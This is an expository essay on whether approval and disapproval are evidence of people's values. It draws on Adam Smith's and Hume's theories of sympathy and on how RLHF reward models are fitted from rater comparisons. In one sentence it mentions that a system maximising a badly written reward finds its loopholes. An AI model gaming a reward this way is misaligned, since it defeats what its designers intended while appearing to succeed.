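# Whether human approval and disapproval are evidence of what people value

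## What would make approval evidence of a person's values?

Approval is a favourable judgment of a reaction, an act or an answer, and disapproval is an unfavourable one. People often treat both as signs of what the person judging cares about. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about what approval is. The question now has practical importance because companies train AI systems on large collections of recorded approvals, partly in the hope that the systems will act on human values.

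In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described someone in a grave mood who thinks the company right to laugh at a joke, though she does not laugh herself. A modern example is a rater whom an AI company pays to assess its system's outputs. A user has asked the system for help planning meals around the Ramadan fast. The rater has no religion and has never fasted, so she has no use for the meal plan, but she marks the answer as good. Both people approve of a response that suits others but not themselves, so it is unclear what their approval shows about their own values.

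A judge's own reaction is what she feels, wants or chooses in response to the situation she is in. Her imagined reaction is the one she reaches by picturing a situation she is not in. Her approval is a judgment, which may rest on either reaction or on neither. Her values are the things that matter to her steadily enough to guide her across many situations. This definition is rough. Sotala (2016) complained in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that none of the proposals for machines that learn human values had given a satisfactory one.

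A person's actual reaction, imagined reaction, approval and values can easily differ. The grave judge may feel bored or worried, but she imagines herself laughing and approves of that laughter. We don't yet know whether she values wit. A man may laugh at a cruel joke and disapprove of himself for laughing. A mother who spends the afternoon doing her accounts values her children's safety the whole time, even though she feels nothing about it.

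### Evidence as a ratio

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. For a judge who may or may not hold some value V, it is

P(she approves | she holds V) / P(she approves | she does not hold V)

where the upright bar means "given that". Bayes' rule supplies the rest. Multiply the odds that she held V, as they stood before the observation, by this ratio, and the product is the odds afterwards.

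Let V be religious observance, and suppose that half the raters hold it, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Someone who holds V approves of the Ramadan answer with probability 0.9, since a few will be inattentive or dislike the menu. Suppose also that people without V judge the answer only by their own wants, and approve with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a single approval raises the odds that the rater is observant to 9 to 1, and the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

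Real people without the value can picture what a fasting person needs, and many of them will approve for that reason. If their probability of approving is 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, the odds become 3 to 2, and the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. Observant raters approve nine times in ten in both cases, so the evidence is weaker only because more people without the value approve. A high approval rate among observant raters is therefore not enough to make approval a reliable sign of the value.

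The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general point. When approval is easy to give, withholding it is stronger evidence about a person's values than giving it. In the second case, someone who holds V withholds approval with probability 0.1 and someone who doesn't hold it does so with probability 0.4. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that she holds V from 0.5 to 0.2, a change three times as large as the increase an approval would have produced.

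Repeated approvals from the same person are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are unlikely to be independent. A non-believer who can imagine fasting well enough to approve of one meal plan will approve of the next five for the same reason. If six approvals were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 11, which would raise the probability above 0.9. In the extreme case, where each person either always approves or never does, six approvals have the same ratio as one, 1.5.

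The ratio also depends on whose values are in question. A company that hires raters usually wants to know whether an answer suits the user. A rater who can imagine the user's position well might approve with probability 0.8 when the answer suits him and 0.2 when it does not, a ratio of 4. A rater who fasts and consults only her own wants would reject good and bad meal plans alike, so her verdicts would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about what suits the user. Imagining another person's position can therefore strengthen approval as evidence of that person's values, provided the rater imagines it correctly, even though it weakens approval as evidence of her own.

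### How AI systems learn from approval

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and adjusts itself to obtain more of a numerical reward. A designer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. Designers looked for an alternative because success is hard to define for, say, a household robot, and a system that maximises a badly written reward will find its loopholes (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written rule with people's judgments. It grew out of work on learning from preferences that two research groups began independently in 2011, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still calls it the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences.

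The procedure starts from a model that can already produce fluent answers. A rater reads a user's request with two candidate answers, A and B, and records which is better. From many such records the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the most common way to fit it uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

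P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of about 1.1 gives 0.75, so if three quarters of raters prefer A to B, the fit pushes r(A) towards a lead of about 1.1 over r(B). Raters need not give absolute marks because only differences count; adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. The developer adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. This penalty is large when the model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

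The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its own starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The word "value" can mislead here, because in reinforcement learning it is a technical term for a numerical estimate of future reward and has little to do with a person's moral or ethical principles (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

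The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish raters' own reactions from their predictions of the user's. If three quarters of raters prefer A because they would like to receive it themselves, A's lead is 1.1. The lead is the same if all the raters would find A useless but three quarters of them think the user would like it. Coyne makes a related distinction among raters who serve as evidence of a community's views. They may be good detectors of what other people think, or they may be members of a representative sample. A detector should imagine other people's reactions, while a member of a sample should report her own. If the instructions don't specify which role raters have, the data will contain both kinds of judgment.

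Fitting one score per answer also treats disagreement as noise around a single fixed preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, question this and suggest writing the score as r(x, y | s), where x is the request, y the answer and s the rater's state at the time, including her mood and attention. Smith's judge allows for her grave mood, but a rater at the end of a distressing shift may not. If these states varied randomly, averaging over many raters would remove most of their effect. If working conditions bias most raters in the same direction, averaging won't remove that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test, and much of the public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, which is a different job from ranking answers.

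There is better evidence that some ratings express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the survey-research term "non-attitude", an answer given to be cooperative by someone who has no opinion. Such a rating is equally likely whatever the rater values, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Working with two datasets of ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining ratings may still not express the raters' own values, because a rater can consistently judge by other people's reactions. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar limit, that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency while measuring the wrong thing.

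### Approval and choice

Economists have often inferred what people want from what they choose. This approach, called revealed preference theory, goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of unobservable quantities such as utility. In the simplest version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X when Y is also an option. A stronger version holds that preferences are nothing more than such patterns of choice.

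Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects the stronger version, partly because we can infer a preference from a choice only if we know what the chooser believed. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Someone who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would be bad at predicting what Sam eats next.

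Even so, choice has a great advantage over approval because the chooser usually has to live with the result. A person who does not value religious observance will seldom keep a month of fasts, even if she can vividly imagine wanting to. The likelihood ratio is therefore high, because its denominator, the probability that someone without the value would make the same choice, is small. A rater, by contrast, can mark a meal plan as good without having to follow it.

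Approval can be evidence of preferences that choices can't reveal, because people have preferences about things they will never be in a position to choose. The usual way to learn of these preferences is to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret the reply, either as one more piece of behaviour or as a report on the speaker's own mind. Taken as behaviour, a rater's mark is a paid choice between two buttons, and it reveals a preference for pressing one of them. Beck's point about belief applies here too, because to infer that she prefers the answer she marked, an observer also has to know what she took the question to be.

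Choices can also misrepresent what a person wants in ways that asking them would correct. The encyclopedia's example is Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines the last piece of fruit in the bowl, an apple, though she would take it if there were also an orange. Sotala cites a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, although they understand the rule. If their pointing were treated as a revealed preference, it would imply that they want fewer treats. Sotala presumes that the children would not want their wishes modelled that way. The researchers did not report how the children felt, but Sotala is probably right. Kaufmann and colleagues give a similar reason for training machines on feedback as well as demonstrations, which is that people often do not behave as they would like a machine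 to.

A harder case, which Sotala takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is the addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. His purchases are evidence of the craving, and his disapproval of himself is evidence of the wish to be free of it. Lambert and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not account for preferences about one's own preferences, so training on his choices would produce a different system from training on his judgments. Settling which desire belongs among his values requires an account of what approving and valuing are, not more data of either kind. The main accounts fall into two families.

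Sympathy accounts, modelled on Smith's, hold that approving of someone's reaction means finding that it agrees with the reaction one has, or would have, when imagining oneself in that person's situation. Reflective-endorsement accounts hold that a person's values consist of the desires and reactions she still supports after examining them. A person could accept both, since the first kind of account concerns what approving is and the second concerns what valuing is. On this combined view, if someone in a grave mood approves of a joke without laughing, her approval is good evidence that she would laugh on another day, but whether she values that sort of humour depends on what she would think of her laughter afterwards.

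## How can someone approve of a reaction she does not have?

Smith held that to approve of a reaction is to find that it agrees with one's own. Someone in a serious mood can approve of laughter she doesn't share, which seems to refute him. Smith raised this case himself, and answered that she approves because she knows she would join in on most other days. What her approval shows about her values therefore depends on how she concludes that she would laugh, and on whether she imagines reacting with her own character or someone else's.

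### Approval as agreement

Nobody can feel another person's pain directly. In Smith's example, a man is on the rack, and his brother can only imagine himself in the same place. The brother then feels a weaker form of what he would feel there. People often react this way without deciding to. They pull back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on someone else's, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and sways with him. Smith used the word "sympathy" for sharing any feeling, including joy as well as grief.

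Sympathy in this sense depends more on the situation than on the visible signs of feeling. Onlookers side against a furious man until they learn what provoked him, because they can picture the danger to his enemies but not the injury to him. Even someone weeping gets only faint sympathy until people know what happened.

The judge therefore starts by picturing the actor's situation in as much detail as she can, then compares her own reaction to it with his. Suppose a colleague is enraged because his manager has promoted someone else. She pictures his years of work and the moment of the announcement, and finds herself annoyed but not enraged, so she thinks some anger is proper but his is excessive. For Smith, to approve of a reaction as suited to its cause is to observe that one entirely sympathises with it, and disapproval grows with the gap between the two reactions.

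To make the comparison, she has to learn what the actor really feels in some way other than imagining it. If she used the same act of imagination to work out both his feeling and the proper one, the two would always agree and she could never disapprove. The philosopher Robert Gordon raised this difficulty, and Herold (2014) answers in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation* that people usually read feelings from behaviour. Herold's mother did not know what hunger felt like until she was about eight, because her own mother never let her go long between meals, yet she could tell when other people were hungry.

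A judge's imagined grief is always weaker than the mourner's, because she keeps remembering that she is safe. The mourner also restrains his grief to a level that other people can go along with. Smith compared the two feelings to musical notes that will never be unisons but may be concords. He did not say how far apart two feelings can be and still be in concord, so the theory leaves the boundary between approval and mild disapproval vague.

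His main argument for the account is an analogy with belief. If the arguments that convince you also convince me, I can't help approving of your opinion, and if they don't, I can't approve of it. Approving of an opinion is the same as noticing that you agree with it, and he thought this was true of feelings too.

An obvious objection is that we sometimes think a person is justified in believing something we know to be false. Herold answers it with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A coin has landed heads, but nobody has seen it. Someone who is certain that it landed heads has a true but unreasonable belief, since he ought to give each side an even chance. We can therefore assess a belief by whether it is true or by how well it suits what the believer knows. Smith needed the second kind of assessment because he wanted to judge feelings by how well they suit their causes. On this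 reading, I approve of your opinion if I would hold it given your evidence. Herold admits that some of Smith's sentences require actual agreement, and suggests that Smith was thinking of cases in which both people have the same evidence. This reading is charitable, but it makes the analogy much stronger and fits what Smith went on to write about feelings.

### The joke and the stranger

The grave judge has other things on her mind and cannot enter into the fun. But she has learned from experience what sort of joke usually makes her laugh, and she can see that this is one. She approves of the company's laughter because she knows that on most occasions she would heartily join in.

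Smith's other case is more serious. A woman sees a visibly distraught stranger in the street, and someone tells her that he has just heard of his father's death. She approves of his grief but may feel almost nothing herself, because she knows neither man, is busy, and doesn't stop to picture what he is going through. But she is sure that if she considered his situation "fully and in all its parts" she would sympathise sincerely. Smith called this conditional sympathy, and he held that her approval rests on her awareness of it. In his account, general rules she learned from earlier occasions, when she did feel something, correct for how little she feels now.

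A judge approves of a reaction when she believes she would share it if she paid proper attention. That belief is a prediction about herself, and it can be wrong. She may be sure a stranger's loss would move her if she had the time, then find that it doesn't when she has the time. Her approval is direct evidence of what she predicts, but it is evidence of her dispositions only to the extent that people predict their own reactions well. Psychologists have tested how well people do this.

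The two predictions also rest on different experience. The judge predicts her reaction to the joke from what has made her laugh before, but her prediction about the stranger rests on a fact about mourners in general, that a father's death naturally causes great sorrow. A person can know that fact without being at all disposed to share the sorrow. Someone who never cared for his own parents knows from funerals what mourners feel, and he will approve of the stranger's grief as readily as anyone. Approval of the grief is therefore nearly as probable from people who don't value family ties as from people who do, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Approval of the joke is better evidence, because a person with no taste for that kind of humour has no past laughter to base the prediction on.

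Later in the book Smith gave general rules a larger role. He thought we form these rules by induction, after noticing what pleases or displeases us in many cases. We then use them to make most of our moral judgments, because our immediate feelings change with health and mood. He also listed four sources of approval. A judge may sympathise with the actor's motives, or with the gratitude of the people he helped. She may notice that his conduct follows the usual rules, or admire it as part of a useful system, as one admires a well-designed machine. Only the first involves sharing the actor's own reaction, and we can't tell which of the four led a judge to approve if she says only "I approve".

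### Two ways of changing places

A judge who imagines being in someone else's situation can imagine being there as herself, with her own tastes and beliefs, or as the other person, with his tastes and beliefs. Smith described both ways of imagining and never quite reconciled them.

Smith wrote that when he consoles someone for the loss of an only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really that person, not what he would suffer if he kept his own character and profession and had a son who died. He was arguing against writers who traced all feeling to self-love. He added that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth although he cannot conceive of suffering her pains as himself. In these cases the judge imagines having the other person's character as well as her circumstances.

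In two of Smith's earlier cases, the judge imagines herself in another person's situation but keeps her own mind. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, unaware that anything is wrong. Onlookers feel an anguish that he doesn't, because they imagine what they would feel in his condition if, impossibly, they could also view it with their present judgment. People pity the dead in the same way, for losing sunlight and conversation, for lying in a cold grave, and for fading from their friends' memories. Smith thought that none of this could affect the happiness of the dead, and that the living feel this pity only because they imagine their own living minds inside dead bodies.

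What a rater's approval is evidence of depends on whether she imagines herself in the user's position or imagines being the user. If the rater with no religion imagines herself in the fasting user's position, she gets hungry at noon and sees no reason not to eat, so she disapproves of a meal plan without lunch. Her disapproval is good evidence of what she values but not of what suits the user. If she imagines being the user, with his faith, she approves of the plan, and her approval is evidence about him.

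The onlookers' response to the man who has lost his reason is an extreme example of imagining someone's situation as oneself rather than as him. Their anguish shows how much they value reason, not what he wants, so anyone who consulted them about his care would learn their priorities. The dead have no reactions to approve of, so people's feelings about them are evidence only about the living, and show that the living value being remembered.

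If a judge imagined having all of the actor's traits, she would reproduce his reaction exactly and, as Herold notes, could never disapprove. Her approval would be certain whatever she valued, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Judging others while keeping all of one's own traits works no better. A man who loves the trumpet and wouldn't mind hearing a neighbour play it would have to conclude that a neighbour who hates the sound is wrong to object.

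### Does sympathy presuppose approval?

Most judges do something in between, so they need to know which traits to adopt. The philosopher Páll Árdal thought that we must use the two methods in different cases. Annette Baier, another philosopher, saw that this threatens the whole theory. If the judge must first decide whether someone's position is worth entering into, she has judged him before she sympathises, so her approval can't consist in sympathy.

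Herold replies that the observer does not have to decide. She always tries to imagine being the actor as completely as she can, but sometimes she fails, for any of three reasons. First, when the actor's feeling is directed against someone else, as resentment is, she also imagines that person's fear, which weakens the resentment she feels on the actor's behalf. Second, her imagined feelings are cooler than real ones, so she cannot become as enraged as he is. Third, she cannot imagine having some reactions at all. Herold takes an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who did not find a certain knock-knock joke funny but could easily imagine being amused by it. He could not imagine being amused by the remark that a leaf had fallen from a tree, because he could think of no way in which it might be amusing.

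The first two obstacles come from Smith, and Herold adds the third on Smith's behalf. Much of the argument depends on the third, because neither of the others explains why we disapprove of someone who laughs when he should cry. I find the reply persuasive against Baier, because being unable to imagine something is not a judgment about it.

When a judge tries hard to imagine being the actor and succeeds, her success is mostly evidence about him. Failure may show the limits of her own sense of humour or capacity for resentment, but it may also come from inexperience. Someone who has never met a person who fasts may find the practice unimaginable until a friend explains it, and her values need not change for that to happen.

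Thomas Brown, a Scottish philosopher who lectured on Smith's theory a generation later, had already suspected that it was circular. According to Herold, Brown complained that Smith generally used "sympathy" to mean sharing a feeling but often used it to mean approving of one. If Smith meant approving, he explained approval with something that already included it.

The commentary *Adam Smith* raises a related objection by comparing people to mirrors. Mirrors can pass an image back and forth, but something has to produce the image first. Likewise, someone must feel resentment before anyone else can share it. If sharing resentment amounts to moral approval, then the original resentment must already contain a moral judgment that does not come from sympathy.

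Smith can answer most of this. The victim's resentment is a reaction, and approval is a judge's later observation that she shares it. The victim can be angry before anyone, including himself, has considered whether his anger is proper. Sayre-McCord's *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* quotes Smith's view that people first judge others and begin to examine their own feelings only when they learn that others judge them too. The reply works well for simple anger or fear, but it is less convincing for resentment if resenting an injury means believing that someone has done wrong. In that case the victim has made a moral judgment before anyone compares feelings, and a judge who shares his resentment shares that judgment too.

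Brown also asks, in *Examination of Dr Smith's System*, what sympathy anyone feels in the petty affairs that are constantly before our eyes, and calls sympathy irregular and capricious. Conditional sympathy is a fair answer to both complaints, because a judge can approve of a small courtesy without feeling anything and can follow a general rule despite her mood. But the more of our approvals rest on rules, the less any one of them shows about the person who gives it, since people with quite different feelings can learn the same rules.

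### Hume's alternative

David Hume had also based approval on sympathy twenty years before Smith, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, but he thought approval was a pleasure that sympathy produces. In his theory, the idea of someone's pleasure or pain can become vivid enough to turn into a pleasure or pain of our own. He compared people to strings wound to the same pitch, where the motion of one spreads to the others.

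Sayre-McCord shows how Hume built approval out of this, using pride as the model. A beautiful house gives its owner pleasure, and because the house is his, the pleasure leads to a second pleasant feeling, pride, directed at himself. If the house belongs to someone else, the second feeling is a kind of love for her. An ugly house produces humility or hatred in the same way. Moral approval is a calm form of love for a person because of a trait of her character, and the pleasure that starts it must come from sympathy with the people the trait benefits. A judge thinks of a generous woman, pictures the relief of those she helps, feels some of their pleasure, and so feels a calm love for her.

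On Hume's theory, the judge never asks whether she would have been generous herself. A miser who enjoys the thought of hungry people eating could approve of the woman who feeds them, and his approval would be evidence that other people's pleasure affects him. On Smith's theory, he can go along with the gratitude of the people she feeds, but he can't approve of her motive unless he finds that he would share it. Hume's kind of approval is therefore better evidence that a judge cares about the people affected, and Smith's is better evidence that she is disposed to act and feel as the actor does.

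The two theories also differ about the grave judge. Sayre-McCord points out that, for Smith, recognising that she would be amused is enough for her to approve of those who are. Hume distinguished feeling approval from judging that something deserves it. A judge whose sympathy is not engaged may know that she would approve if it were, but she does not yet feel approval. On Hume's view, someone who marks an answer as good while feeling nothing has judged that it merits approval. Hume called the standard for such judgments the general point of view, and Smith assigned it to an impartial spectator.

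Hume thought Smith's book was inconsistent. Smith had claimed that sympathy is always agreeable, but also that we sympathise with grief, and sharing someone's grief should be painful. Smith replied that approval involves two feelings. The first is the feeling the judge shares with the actor, which is painful if that feeling is grief. The second comes from noticing that their feelings coincide, and is always pleasant. Smith held that approval consists in the second. For example, two friends at a funeral can both be miserable and still be glad that they feel the same way. Sayre-McCord calls the reply reasonable, and it does remove the contradiction.

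The idea that approval includes pleasure in a shared feeling fits less well with the rest of the book. The busy passer-by does not share the grief, so she has no shared feeling to enjoy, and it is hard to believe that she enjoys the thought that she would have shared it. Smith himself argued elsewhere that the feelings involved in approving different things often have nothing in common. He needed the pleasure to answer Hume, but the matching account does not require it. A rater can notice that she would want the same answer as the user without enjoying that fact.

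### Sharing a reaction and condemning it

Two colleagues envy a third who has won a prize. One of them admits that she feels the same envy as the other, but thinks they should both be ashamed of it. If approval were simply agreement in feeling, she would have to approve of the other's envy. Árdal made this objection using anger as his example.

Herold answers that the feeling that counts is the one the judge has when she imagines being in the actor's place, which may differ from what she feels in her own. This distinction explains many cases. For example, two diners may both be angry with a waiter who spilled soup on only one of them. The one with soup on her shirt can think her own anger proper and her companion's excessive. The distinction does not help with the envious colleagues, because they are in the same position, so the one judging feels almost the same when she imagines being the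 other.

Smith could explain her disapproval in other ways. To judge her envy as an onlooker, she must also picture the prize-winner, who has done nothing wrong and would be hurt by it. The envy she imagines will be weaker than the envy she feels, and she may find that as an onlooker she cannot go along with it. She might also know a general rule against envy, which she formed from her reactions to it in other people. I think this explains most ordinary self-criticism. But suppose she has calmed down and considered the winner's side, still finds the envy easy to enter into, and condemns it anyway. Smith can then appeal only to the rule, but she learned it from her own past reactions, so it ought to have softened if envy no longer repels her. A simpler explanation is that she does not want to be an envious person. That is a desire about her own desires, which an account based on matching was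 not designed to explain.

The opposite problem is approval without agreement. Someone who finds her friend's favourite poem dreadful may say she has no objection to his liking it. Smith observed that people easily overlook such differences because a poem or a picture affects neither of them personally, whereas indifference to a friend's misfortune makes the friendship impossible. But on his theory, overlooking a taste is different from approving of it, so she still disapproves of her friend's admiration for the poem even though she doesn't mind it.

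Other cases are harder to dismiss as tolerance. A woman who can't stand liquorice may think her husband's enjoyment of it entirely proper. If she can share his pleasure by imagining that she tastes it with his palate, she approves in the full sense. Smith describes a reader who has read a poem too often to enjoy it alone but can enjoy reading it to a companion, because she sees it as it appears to him. Both women approve, but only the reader's approval is evidence of a taste of her own, because she used to enjoy the poem herself and the other woman never liked liquorice.

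A rater who marks a playlist of music she dislikes as a good answer may be doing the same thing. She may equally have approved without imagining anything, because she thinks people should have the music they ask for. This belief is also a value, and it is more general than a taste in music.

### Is disapproval weaker evidence?

On Smith's account, a judge approves when the reaction she imagines having is roughly the same as the actor's, so an observer can infer her imagined reaction from her approval. If she disapproves, the observer learns only that her imagined reaction differs from the actor's. A judge who disapproves of a man's behaviour after his son's death may think he wept too much, or too little. Herold quotes Smith's remark that a man who felt no more for his own son's death than for the death of someone else's son would earn our strongest disapproval. An observer who knows only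 that the judge disapproved can't tell whether she values self-command or open grief.

Disapproval can also result from failing to check whether one sympathises with a reaction. Smith wrote that not approving of a reaction is the same as observing that we do not entirely sympathise with it, and later in the same paragraph he treated anyone who feels nothing corresponding as having to disapprove. This can't be right as it stands, because the passer-by in the street feels nothing and approves. A judge may observe that she sympathises, observe that she doesn't, or never check. Herold treats a failure of sympathy that comes from error, such as picturing the situation wrongly, as a misjudgment and not as real disapproval. The distinction is sound, but an outsider who sees only the verdict usually can't tell a misjudgment from real disapproval.

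How much this matters depends on what inattentive judges do. In the earlier Ramadan example, observant raters approved the plan at a rate of 0.9 and the others at 0.6. A refusal lowered the probability that a rater was observant from 0.5 to 0.2, while an approval raised it only to 0.6. Now suppose that 30 per cent of each group never picture the fast and reject the plan because it looks strange. Approval rates fall to 0.63 and 0.42, but their ratio is still 1.5, so an approval still raises the probability to 0.6. Refusal rates rise to 0.37 and 0.58, so a refusal now lowers the probability only to 0.39, which makes it barely more informative than an approval.

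If the same 30 per cent approve out of politeness or habit, the effect reverses. Only attentive raters refuse, so the ratio between the refusal rates is unchanged, and a refusal again lowers the probability to 0.2. The approval rates rise to 0.93 and 0.72, so an approval raises the probability only to 0.56.

So disapproval is not always weaker evidence than approval. Inattention weakens whichever verdict people give by default, and Smith's observations suggest that the default depends on the feeling being judged. Visible grief and joy attract some sympathy at once, and everyone knows the rules about bereavement, so a careless judge will usually approve of a mourner. Someone who disapproves has therefore probably thought about it, which makes her verdict informative. Visible anger repels people until they know its cause, so a careless judge will usually condemn an angry man, and someone who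 disapproves of his anger may simply not know what provoked it.

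## When is approval of a reaction correct?

Someone who condemns an angry man before she knows what provoked him may change her mind when she finds out. She will probably say that her earlier disapproval was a mistake, not just that she no longer feels it. To make sense of this, a theory has to distinguish reactions that people approve of from reactions that deserve approval. Sayre-McCord calls them "approved" and "approvable", and argues that Hume and Smith each tried to explain both.

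### Praise and praiseworthiness

Smith thought that people care about this difference in their own lives. Besides wanting praise, a person wants to be praiseworthy, or to be something that deserves praise "though it should be praised by nobody". His main evidence was that praise gives little pleasure when we know it rests on a mistake. He wrote that anyone who applauds us for something we did not do is applauding another person. He also thought a woman who wears make-up should get little satisfaction from compliments on her complexion, because they remind her what people would think of her bare skin. And someone who has behaved well can take comfort in that even if nobody finds out, because she knows people would approve if they did.

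He also argued that people need both desires, because the desire for approval alone would only make them want to look virtuous and hide their vices. To want to be good, they must also want to be what they approve of in others.

Smith knew that people are less consistent than this. Boasters enjoy applause for adventures they have invented, and false blame hurts even sensible people who are sure of their innocence. A court in Toulouse had Jean Calas executed after wrongly convicting him of murdering his son. As Smith tells it, Calas's last words were to ask the monk beside him whether he could really believe him guilty. Smith thought false blame affects sensible people more than undeserved praise does because pain is sharper than pleasure, and because a denial puts an end to undeserved praise at once but may not clear someone of a false charge. The case supports his distinction, because Calas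 knew that he did not deserve the blame and suffered from it anyway.

A mistaken approval can still be good evidence of what a person values. Suppose a woman praises her neighbour for pulling a child out of a river, when somebody else did it. Her praise is mistaken, but it is just as good evidence that she values that kind of courage as it would be if the story were true. As with choices, an observer has to know what she believed to infer what she values.

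### Hume's and Smith's standards

Hume noticed that our moral judgments vary less than our feelings. We may feel warmer towards our own diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus in a history book, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. We also feel more warmly about a politician who serves our own country today than about one who served a distant country long ago, yet we admit that their merit may be equal.

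Hume thought that people learn to correct their feelings because they would otherwise contradict each other constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) connects this with his remarks about language. I speak only for myself if I call a man my rival, but if I call him depraved, I expect my listeners to agree. I therefore have to judge him from a position they can share.

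A judge who takes up what Hume called the general point of view ignores her own interests and relies on sympathy with other people. She considers the effects a kind of character usually has, regardless of its effects in this case. A generous woman in prison can't help anyone, but generosity usually helps people, so it is still a virtue in her. The judge also attends to the person's "narrow circle", Hume's term for the people around the person being judged. For a parent this is mainly the family, and for a statesman it is the country.

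Hume accepted an uncomfortable consequence of the last restriction. When the interests of two countries conflict, he wrote, we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country and disregard the harm to its rivals. Citizens of both countries could then agree that a minister who ruined the neighbouring state was a good one. The standard makes judges agree, but it doesn't give equal weight to everyone the minister affects.

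Smith began from the desire to be praiseworthy and asked whose approval would satisfy it. He ruled out praise from people who don't know the facts or have something to gain, and concluded that we measure ourselves against an imagined spectator who is well informed and has no particular connection with anyone involved. To weigh my interests against yours, I have to look at them as a third person would.

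The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same reaction. Suppose a patient woman loses her temper over something trivial. Hume's standard applies to lasting traits of character, and her patience usually benefits the people around her, so one outburst hardly counts against her. Smith's spectator imagines facing the same provocation, finds that it would not make him angry, and disapproves. Smith's standard is therefore more useful for judging single reactions.

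Frazer, in *Smith contra Slote*, points out that we can disapprove of our own approvals when we imagine how an impartial spectator would see us. For example, someone who enjoyed hearing that a court had given a burglar a long sentence might picture a calm stranger watching her and dislike how readily she approved. Frazer reads Smith as holding that to approve of behaviour is to judge it proper, while Sayre-McCord reads him as separating feeling approval from judging that something deserves it. Approval can be mistaken on both readings.

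### What justifies the chosen conditions?

A blue coat looks grey at dusk but is still blue. On a familiar account of colour, to be blue is to look a certain way to people with normal eyesight in normal light. The coat then has no true colour apart from how it looks in that light, so nobody could discover its true colour first and then choose the light that reveals it. On this model, a reaction deserves approval if a judge in the right conditions would approve of it. Hume himself made the comparison with colour.

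On this model, the approval of impartial people is what makes a reaction deserve approval. We therefore can't defend the impartiality condition in the most natural way, by saying that impartial people see which reactions deserve approval. The lack of such a defence hardly matters for colour, because if people had settled on candlelight as the standard, they would sort coats differently and nobody would be worse off. It matters more for approval, because a change in the conditions could change whom people punish.

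Hume defended his conditions by arguing that they explain how people already judge, including when they accuse each other of judging badly. Smith argued that only an informed and impartial spectator's approval satisfies a desire people already have. These arguments are evidence that people use such standards, but not that people should use them.

Sayre-McCord finds a further requirement in both Hume and Smith, that a standard must pass its own test. Hume wrote that we must approve of our sense of virtue as well as of virtue. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had thought that calling the moral sense good or evil made no more sense than calling the power of taste sweet or bitter. Smith disagreed, and he seems to be right, because a way of judging people, unlike a standard of colour, can have the qualities it is used to judge, such as cruelty or fairness.

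Hume's standard could fail the test, because someone might list the traits she approves of from the general point of view, consider how that pattern of approval affects people, and disapprove of it. On Smith's theory, the test looks too easy to pass. If approving of a reaction is noticing that one would react the same way, a spectator who reviews her own approvals will always find that she shares them. Adding a second spectator to check the first doesn't help, because we would then have to explain why the second wasn't the standard from the start.

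Sayre-McCord suggests testing Smith's standard by asking whether the impartial spectator would approve of people relying on her reactions when they judge. The standard could fail this test. For example, the spectator might find that parents who constantly tried to judge impartially became cold towards their children.

Passing this test would still prove little, and Sayre-McCord grants that it provides no independent grounds for a standard. Members of a clan who judge everything by the clan's honour may heartily approve of judging that way. The test can rule out standards that fail by their own criteria, but it can't show which of the standards that pass is correct.

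### What makes disapproval moral?

*A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem* (Kauppinen, 2009) uses impartial sympathy for another purpose, to explain how moral disapproval differs from other kinds of dislike. This is difficult for expressivists, who believe that thinking an act wrong consists in having an attitude against it. They can't define moral disapproval as disapproval of what one thinks wrong, because they are trying to explain what it is to think something wrong.

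The expressivist Simon Blackburn suggested that a person's values are the concerns she also cares about keeping. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied with a counterexample. Someone may dislike Wagner's music, be glad that she dislikes it, and resist every attempt to change her mind, without thinking that the music is immoral. Endorsing her own dislike might make good taste one of her values, but it doesn't make the dislike a moral judgment.

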